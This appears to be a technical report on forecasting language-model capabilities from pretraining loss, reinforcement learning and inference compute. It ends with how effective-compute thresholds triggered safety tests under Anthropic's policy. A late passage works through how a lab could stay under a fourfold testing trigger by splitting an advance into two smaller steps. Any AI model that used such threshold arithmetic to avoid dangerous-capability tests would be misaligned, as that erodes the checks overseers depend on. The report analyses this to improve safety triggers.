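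*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. On some tasks, performance improved only after the loss fell below a threshold, even on a continuous metric. So the choice of metric probably explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Either way, a forecaster can infer almost nothing from scores near zero about when they will rise.

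### Making the test easier with hints

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues proposed avoiding scores near zero by giving the small models enough help to get some answers right. They tried three kinds of hint. "Truncation" puts the first part of a correct worked solution in the prompt. "Masking" shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. "Logit mixing" lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token the small model writes. Each model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The method multiplies the teacher's logits by the hint level H, then adds them to the small model's logits.

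When H is zero, the model takes the original test with no hints. Without hints, Delphi's scores on GSM8K hardly rise until 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7 per cent.

More help had much the same effect as more compute, so one curve could describe both:

$$\text{Acc}(C, H) = \max\big(F,\; A_{\min} + (A_{\max} - A_{\min})\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

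F is the score that very weak models get, A_min and A_max are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve σ, and the three β constants set its steepness and position. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, raising the hint level by a third would help as much as using ten times as much compute. A lab fits the curve to its small models' scores at every hint level, then sets H to zero and C to the compute of the planned run. The hinted scores help locate the rise in accuracy, which the small models' scores without hints are too low to show.

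Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to fit this curve to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. It predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores missed by 13 points. Forecasts from the logit-mixing curve remained fairly accurate when the researchers changed the cutoff to include more or fewer small models, with an average error of 3.3 points and a largest error of 6.6.

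The accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The researchers averaged three models trained with different random seeds at every budget below 10^23 FLOP. With only Delphi's original seed at each budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The researchers also chose the form of the curve after seeing how all the Delphi models responded to hints, so a forecast registered in advance would be a stronger test.

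They then tried masking and truncation on finished models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one extreme case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 per cent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. The main examples all come from families in which some models scored zero and others did not, which is where a standard curve is least accurate.

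Giving a model hints requires either worked solutions or a stronger model. A weak model may not be able to use worked solutions. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12 per cent under truncation, even with the entire solution in the prompt. Logit mixing helps weaker models more, but in this form the teacher model must share their tokenizer. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had the solution in its prompt. For the finished families, the teacher was the largest model in each fitted set, and the forecasts were poor. A company at the frontier would also lack a stronger outside model, and its hardest tests may have no worked solutions.

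The same experiments show how badly loss can rank weak models. The researchers took seven models with very low scores on each test and ranked them by their loss on the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, the loss ranking scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. A single hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five or six ordinary attempts. The models were very hard to rank on Humanity's Last Exam because their true scores were all between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent. Their order also changed a great deal when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts succeeded.

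### Tasks that do not improve steadily

Some tasks are hard to forecast even when small models score well above zero. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the models that Gadre and colleagues had used to forecast average error, and looked at 46 tasks one by one. They counted a task as predictable if its scores stayed close to a simple curve:

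$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are constants. Plotting y against e^(cx) should give a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) met this standard. The other 28 followed one of five patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It moves too erratically for a close fit |
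| Trendless | It shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve |

Some of the tasks outside the 39 per cent may still be predictable. The two-step method assumes an S-shaped curve, so it could fit a breakthrough task that this standard rejects.

Small changes to the test can also change the pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those from DataDecide, a public collection of small models. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend across Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, but not across DataDecide's, whose losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out a third test, Social IQa, because one version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

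*Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper also led by Lourie, is more hopeful. It argues that problems caused by poorly tuned small models carry over to benchmark forecasts, and that better metrics remove some of the irregularity, though not all of it. But poor tuning is a better explanation for bad forecasts from compute than for the 39 per cent figure. If loss determines ability, as the paper assumes for models trained on the same data, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the curve of score against loss. The paper's tuning experiments also measured loss rather than scores on the 46 tasks, so they can't show how many of the irregular tasks better tuning would fix.

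*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to predict task accuracy from token-level results instead of an average loss. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the curves received the true later losses and the network did not. A version of the network trained on past accuracy alone did better on eight of the ten main benchmarks than a version trained on past accuracy plus the average token probability.

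The network needs data from the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest, so it is more useful for monitoring a run than for deciding whether to start one. Some tasks remain hard to predict with every method. On BoolQ, the best method was off by 5.2 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average score from past runs.

### Equal loss, different ability

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced models with the same loss but different abilities. They trained on artificial text from generators with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. Most of these models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. To test a model, the researchers usually froze its parameters and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations.

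| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities had the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. It contained no useful internal representations for the classifier to build on. Larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 points more accurate than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, depending on the text. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling also improved accuracy.

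Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness. A model is flatter if small changes to its parameters raise its loss less. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks. Real language models are much further from their lowest possible loss than the models in this study, so the effect of size may be weaker or absent in ordinary pretraining. But flatness also affects how much a model retains of what it learned after fine-tuning, and the evidence for that includes results from real language models.

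### When more pretraining makes a worse finished model

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did better on every task tested than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. It did no better than a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so doubling the pretraining compute had not improved the fine-tuned model.

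To find the cause, they trained small models from scratch and changed their parameters by a fixed amount, either with random noise or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. The longer a model's pretraining had lasted, the more the same change damaged it. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs this growing fragility, but eventually the fragility can win. An approximation shows what determines the damage:

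$$\text{increase in pretraining loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

Δ is the change in the parameters, and κ is the sharpness of the loss in the direction of that change. Doubling Δ quadruples the damage, and so does quadrupling κ. Pretraining loss, measured before the parameters change, contains no information about κ.

Springer and colleagues did not see the reversal in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model falls between them at about 1,900, so these experiments don't show whether it was trained past the point where the reversal begins.

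Some changes to a training recipe reduce forgetting during fine-tuning without lowering the pretraining loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SAM, an optimizer that searches for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Models trained with SAM forgot less during fine-tuning than models with the same pretraining loss trained with AdamW. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 per cent.

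Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step and leaves the loss similar or slightly worse. A lab that used it for a whole run and judged it by loss would calculate a compute multiplier of about 0.5 or less and reject it. The learning rate schedule that gives the lowest loss may also not be the best one for fine-tuning. In one set of small models, lowering the rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 per cent gave the best results after fine-tuning.

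*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same conflict in 1-billion-parameter models, where sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). It is less certain that learning-rate decay is the cause in larger models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that forgetting increased as pretraining went on, but its direct test of decay on a 3-billion-parameter model was probably too short to measure sharpness reliably.

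A base model's scores can also understate what it can do after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that base models often scored lower than others trained with less compute, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were close to those best scores on a knowledge test but far below them in mathematics and instruction-following. A lab comparing two recipes for a finished product should therefore give models from both the same post-training and test them again.

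### Why changes in data are the hard case

Loss predicts capability much better when models share their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the loss of over 6,000 checkpoints on general text against their loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings left the points on almost the same curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved the curve only slightly, but changing the training data moved it a long way.

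The table shows Llama models with 417 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The first loss is averaged over five collections of general text, and the second over five tests.

| Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 |

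A lab would pick the Pile if it chose its data by loss on general text, and FineWeb-Edu if it chose by loss on the answers. The C4 and FineWeb-Edu models have the same general loss but very different test results. About five-sixths of that gap comes from MMLU, and the C4 model was slightly better on two of the other four tests. So the data changed which abilities the model had, and an average over a different set of tests could have shown a much smaller gap.

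These results seem to conflict with Liu's finding that larger models do better at equal loss. One likely reason is that Liu's models were close to their lowest possible loss, while these were not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, so their result is compatible with Springer's. They measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. They mention an exception, in which other researchers found that adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. The model-growth multipliers described earlier may therefore not match the gain in ability if they were calculated from loss.

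A multiplier calculated from loss can also be used for ability only when the training data is the same, because then a model that matches the baseline's loss should also roughly match its ability. Suppose a baseline scores 37 per cent on an exam at 10^22 FLOP and 62 per cent at 10^23. A model trained on new data with 10^22 FLOP has the same validation loss as the baseline at that compute but scores 62 per cent. Its multiplier is 1 if the lab uses loss and 10 if it uses the exam. If the new data consists largely of exam questions, the multiplier of 10 may not hold for other tasks.

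Changing the validation text doesn't solve the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. When they measured loss on web text, both groups had the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they measured it on programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at the same loss, probably because learning code had lowered the RedPajama models' loss on programs without helping them on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of reading comprehension, changing the validation text reversed which training data looked better.

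The method is most reliable for changes to the architecture or optimizer and least reliable for changes to the data. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues limit their recommendations for small-scale experiments to changes in the model. But Patel and Han's experiments suggest that much of the progress may come from data, which may be the larger source of improvement.

### Checks before relying on a forecast

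Someone who relies on a forecast, or on a multiplier calculated from loss, can check five things.

1. **Training data.** If two recipes use different data, plot benchmark scores against loss for small models trained with each. The task has to be easy enough for small models to do better than chance. Lourie and colleagues did this when they compared two positions for normalization layers, and all the models followed one trend. If the recipes produce separate curves, compare them by their scores on several kinds of task, not by their loss.
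2. **Scores near zero.** Find out how many of the small models beat chance, and whether models trained with different seeds give similar forecasts. If few of them beat chance, the forecast depends on hints, a soft metric or other labs' models, and each of these needs its own test.
3. **The particular task.** Look at the plot for the task in question and not only at an average. The models should cover a wide range of losses, and the prompts, answer options and marking should be the same at every size.
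4. **Larger models held out.** Ask how well the method predicted this task for larger models that played no part in the fit, and how much more compute those models used. An accurate forecast of loss is not a substitute.
5. **Fine-tuning.** Fine-tune several small models from each recipe in the same way, trying more than one learning rate. If the order of the recipes changes, pretraining loss is the wrong basis for choosing between them. Include models with as many tokens per parameter as the planned one, because the damage may not appear in shorter runs.

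## Accounting for reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, such as web pages and books. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and the optimizer makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable. This doesn't reward better prediction of existing text, so a model can improve greatly at mathematics or programming while its pretraining loss stays the same or rises. Using tools or reasoning for longer at inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't change the pretraining loss.

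Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. At its highest effort setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48. On the hardest MATH problems, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50. Epoch AI thinks the extra training for o1 probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For a model like Chinchilla, 10 per cent more pretraining would lower the loss by only about 0.003 nats on the corrected Hoffmann curve. Part of o1's gain comes from reasoning for longer before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

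Loss on the model's own output is no better as a guide. Reflection AI found that during Beam's reinforcement learning, the average loss on the tokens the model generated rose from 0.37 to 0.50 nats, although its scores were improving. The loss on reasoning tokens rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.69, and the loss on final answers fell from 0.25 to 0.06. If the output contained no other kinds of token, the average rose only because reasoning grew from about a third of the output to 70 per cent.

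### Converting a gain into pretraining compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is how many times as much pretraining compute a model would need to get the same benchmark score without the improvement. It is like a compute multiplier, but based on a benchmark score instead of the loss.

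One case from Davidson and colleagues is a verifier, a model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Training one on human judgements of every reasoning step instead raised the score by about 8 points. Davidson and colleagues converted this gain into compute as follows.

1. With the usual verifier, a smaller model scored 52 per cent, and one with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72.
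2. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, those 20 points are worth a factor of 200.
3. The 8-point gain is 8/20, or 0.4, of that distance.
4. The CEG is therefore 200^0.4, or about 8.

The CEG depends heavily on how much pretraining helps with the test. If 200 times more compute had raised the score by only 5 points, the same 8-point gain would have a CEG of 200^1.6, or about 4,800. A high CEG can therefore mean either that the improvement is large or that more pretraining hardly helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, the straight-line method gave a CEG of 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

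The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also varies by task. Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator and a search engine, had a CEG above 20 on mathematics and factual questions but showed no significant gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool. For agents that browse the web or run experiments, the CEG may be meaningless, because no amount of pretraining would let a model without tools do the task.

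Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, whose authors may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own methods. They also suspect that combining several improvements on the same task doesn't multiply their gains.

The CEG excludes the compute used to make the improvement. In 2023 this omission hardly mattered, because fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute. But if a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a CEG of 8 corresponds to a compute multiplier of only 4, because the total compute has doubled.

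### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

A lab also needs to know what further reinforcement learning would achieve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. With B at 1.7, the model makes 76 per cent of its total gain by twice C_mid, 91 per cent by four times and 97 per cent by eight times.

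The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the second half followed it closely. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Three runs of a smaller experiment suggested an error margin of about 0.02. The kind of power law used for pretraining did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

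This extrapolation is much shorter than those in the best forecasts of pretraining loss. Marin predicted Delphi's loss from models trained with 1/300 of the compute, while Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from the first half. They tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from the collection used for training. Their formula assumes that the model and training data stay fixed.

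Two reinforcement learning recipes can have different performance ceilings, which complicates any compute multiplier between them. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The original version can't reach a score of 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the more precise version has no finite multiplier over it at that score. The same problem arises in pretraining when the target loss is below the baseline's floor. The ranking of recipes can also change during training. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, so a short test would have favoured the worse choice.

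### When the curves disagree

Another common choice is a log-linear curve, which adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute and has no ceiling. Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

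Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good fit early in a run therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

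The apparent gain can also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. The same training run could therefore have a high CEG for users who take the first answer and a CEG below 1 for users who can check many. On BoxNet, however, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

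In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) looked for a smoother measure, using small game-playing networks instead of language models. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement earns, so the average score can jump or stall without a matching change in skill. They instead compared every pair of networks on the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a 241-point lead means winning about 80 per cent of the time.

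The Elo trend extrapolated well to up to 100 times more compute, while average scores did not. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute.

### What Beam's run shows

Reflection AI used reinforcement learning to train Beam's agentic expert, the version for reasoning and long tasks, on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks from a pool of nearly a million. Reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as many chip-days as pretraining, which used the same kind of chip.

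The ratio in FLOP could be very different, because generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 chips to generate attempts and 16 to train on them. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If the model trained on every token it generated, the generating chips did about a quarter of the useful arithmetic, and each did about a twelfth as much as a training chip.

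Reflection AI reports that scores kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the model solved 35 per cent of tasks in one attempt 79 per cent of the way through the run, and 41 per cent at the end. Some skills carried over to other tasks. The score on BrowseComp, which tests web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks.

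These results are good evidence that a large run can keep producing gains, but they don't show how much the next doubling of compute would add. The curves plot scores against the share of the run completed, and the company changed the mix of tasks five times. It also introduced harder software tasks at the 83 per cent mark, between the two DeepSWE measurements, so some of that 6-point gain may have come from better tasks rather than more compute. Khatri's formula assumes fixed data, so a ceiling fitted to this run would be hard to interpret.

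The curves also describe the agentic expert, not the released model, Beam. Reflection AI later made Beam by combining this expert with another one trained for alignment.

### How pretraining limits later gains

Pretraining loss can help predict how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, if the models being compared get the same later training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, because it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning there. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

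Pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well for a given amount of reinforcement learning compute. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A lab therefore can't simply add the contributions of the two stages, because the value of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining before it.

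The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, scored on a single attempt, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little, and further pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues looks at the same relationship across thousands of published models. For each benchmark, it estimates a boundary that 98 per cent of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below:

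$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C)$$

Here y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set the position and steepness of the S-shaped curve σ. Using the 98th percentile instead of the single best score keeps one unusual model from determining the result.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
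| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many fields | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The boundaries for BBH, MMLU-Pro, MUSR and GPQA held for newer models. On each benchmark, the share of models from the next period that fell below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The boundary for instruction-following shifted somewhat, and the one for mathematics kept rising.

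The mathematics figure in the table is therefore out of date. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues put the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model at 94 per cent on the same test by the end of their data. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP. Its boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, was only 52 per cent, so better post-training had made up for small size much less on that test.

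A developer can use these boundaries to judge what a pretraining budget makes possible, but not how much post-training would be needed. The horizontal axis counts only pretraining compute, so two models at the same point may have had very different amounts of reinforcement learning. The boundaries also reflect the methods in use when developers trained these models, and a new method could raise them.

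### Compute spent on each answer

A model can also improve its score by using more compute when it answers. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a coding model with 300 million parameters made a million attempts per problem and beat a 9-billion-parameter model that made a thousand, even though the larger model had used about 100 times more training compute. Both systems used tests to choose which attempts to submit, so substituting inference compute for training compute works best where answers are easy to check.

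Whether using more inference compute in place of training compute saves compute overall depends on how often people use the model. Davidson and colleagues describe a GPT-3 model with 6 to 7 billion parameters that wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, while a verifier picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had used 26 times more training compute. But writing and checking 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute as writing one, so each answer required nearly eight times as much compute as an answer from the larger model.

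With solutions of about 200 tokens, the smaller model would take 3.0 × 10^23 fewer FLOP to train but an extra 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP to answer each question. After roughly 650 million questions, the extra inference compute would equal the training compute saved. A company serving the public could pass that point, but the extra compute would be trivial for a company testing whether a model can do something dangerous even once.

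### Reporting the stages separately

Researchers have no accepted way to combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference into one effective-compute figure. Adding up the FLOP assumes that an operation is equally valuable in every stage, which the o1 comparison suggests is badly wrong. Converting everything into a CEG gives a different answer for each benchmark and number of attempts. Inference compute can't be converted into training compute at a fixed rate, because the total depends on how much the model is used. Anthropic's earlier safety policy avoided converting post-training gains into effective compute by letting them build up for at most six months before new tests.

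The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to establish. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, while Epoch AI puts it at 20 per cent. The lower figure appears to compare GPU-hours, but counting operations instead would normally make reinforcement learning's share even smaller, so the difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Grading can also add to the total, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute used to evaluate rewards in its comparisons.

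A developer can instead report each stage in its own terms.

| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | FLOP, and the compute multiplier over a named baseline on named text |
| Reinforcement learning | FLOP for generating, training and grading, with scores on a fixed set of held-out tasks as compute grows |
| Inference | Scores at several limits on tokens and attempts, with and without tools |
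| Any CEG | The benchmark, the baseline models and their scores, and whether the compute for the improvement is included |

Reflection AI plotted Beam's DeepSWE scores against answer length, before reinforcement learning and at three points during it. At similar lengths, the later versions scored higher than the version before reinforcement learning, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain. The final version's scores kept rising up to the highest effort setting shown, which suggests that a score at one setting would have understated what the model could do with more inference compute.

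## Using effective compute to trigger safety tests

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar rules.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The policy set out a series of safety levels, each requiring stronger security and safeguards than the one below. If a test showed that a model was approaching the next level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, the company would pause training.

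The fourfold interval depended on a sixfold "safety buffer". Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the tests first give a warning at 10. Tests at just under 10 units give no warning. The next tests, at just under 40 units, give the warning before the model reaches 60. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 while the company finishes testing. If the interval were longer than sixfold, a model could go from no warning to dangerous between two tests.

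Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to measure this by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example through cross-entropy loss on a test set. The definition linked to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan and colleagues) and "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). "Predictability and Surprise" argues that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities often aren't, which is a reason to be careful about using loss as a safety trigger. Version 1.0 did not specify a baseline recipe, a test set or a fitted curve.

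For a model like Chinchilla, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by only about 1.7 per cent on the corrected Hoffmann curve. An error of 0.2 per cent in the loss would therefore shift the trigger to between 3.4 and 4.8 times the compute. That is probably accurate enough for scheduling tests, provided the loss tracks the abilities the company is worried about.

### The case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

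In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was faster and cheaper than its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model did not reach the fourfold threshold, so the policy did not require the full set of safety tests, although its scores had risen, in one case sharply.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
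| Internal coding test | 38% | 64% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.1% | 71.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many fields) | 86.8% | 88.7% |

In the internal coding test, the model had to fix a bug or add a feature in a real open-source codebase, usually by editing three or four files. It could run code and correct its mistakes, but it couldn't see the tests used to grade the result. The 26-point gain was larger than the 21-point gap between Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family. Anthropic's safety test for autonomous abilities was similar to this coding test, so the gain came in an area the trigger was meant to cover.

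Anthropic chose to test the model anyway, for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous work. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR, an independent evaluator, made an initial study of its autonomy. The model stayed below Anthropic's thresholds of concern. The company described the gains in risky areas as consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques it had used. (Elicitation means getting better results from a model, for example through prompting or tools.)

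Some outside readers thought the result showed that a fourfold interval was too wide. One suggested that Anthropic should commit to reconsidering both its forecasting method and its threshold if a model scored at least 10 per cent higher than forecast on any test relevant to dangerous abilities. That seems sensible, because the company could then use a surprising test score to correct the trigger. It would also have to record a forecast for each test in advance. Version 1.0 already called for internal capability forecasts before each training run, but the addendum doesn't compare the coding score with one.

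Others questioned what Anthropic had measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower price suggested that it might be a smaller model trained on more text, and effective compute can be read in two ways for overtrained models. Under the recipe reading, a company could make a large advance in two steps that each stay under the threshold. The table gives an example that assumes the corrected Hoffmann constants, one unchanged recipe and a first model the size of Chinchilla.

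| Model | Effective compute, recipe reading | Effective compute, equal-loss reading |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 23 billion parameters, 12.6 trillion tokens | 3 | 1.1 |
| 210 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens | 9 | 9 |

If the company compares each model only with the one before, effective compute triples twice under the recipe reading, and neither step triggers a test. Under the equal-loss reading, it barely changes and then rises eightfold, so the third model triggers a test. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one, as Anthropic later specified, also triggers a test of the third model, because that model has nine times the effective compute of the first on either reading. But if the company chose to fully test the middle model, it would then compare the third model with the middle one, and the third would not trigger a test under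 the recipe reading.

The addendum doesn't give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effective compute or explain how it was estimated, so outsiders can't tell whether overtraining affected the result. At least three other factors could have made the score jump without a fourfold increase.

- **Post-training.** Fine-tuning and better elicitation can greatly improve coding without lowering pretraining loss. This fits Anthropic's own explanation.
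- **Training data.** More or better code in the training mixture could raise coding ability while barely changing the loss on a general test set.
- **A steep part of the curve.** Scores between 38 and 64 per cent are in the range where an S-shaped curve rises fastest. The odds of solving a problem rose about 2.9-fold. If ten times more compute normally multiplied those odds by more than about six, an increase of less than fourfold would be enough.

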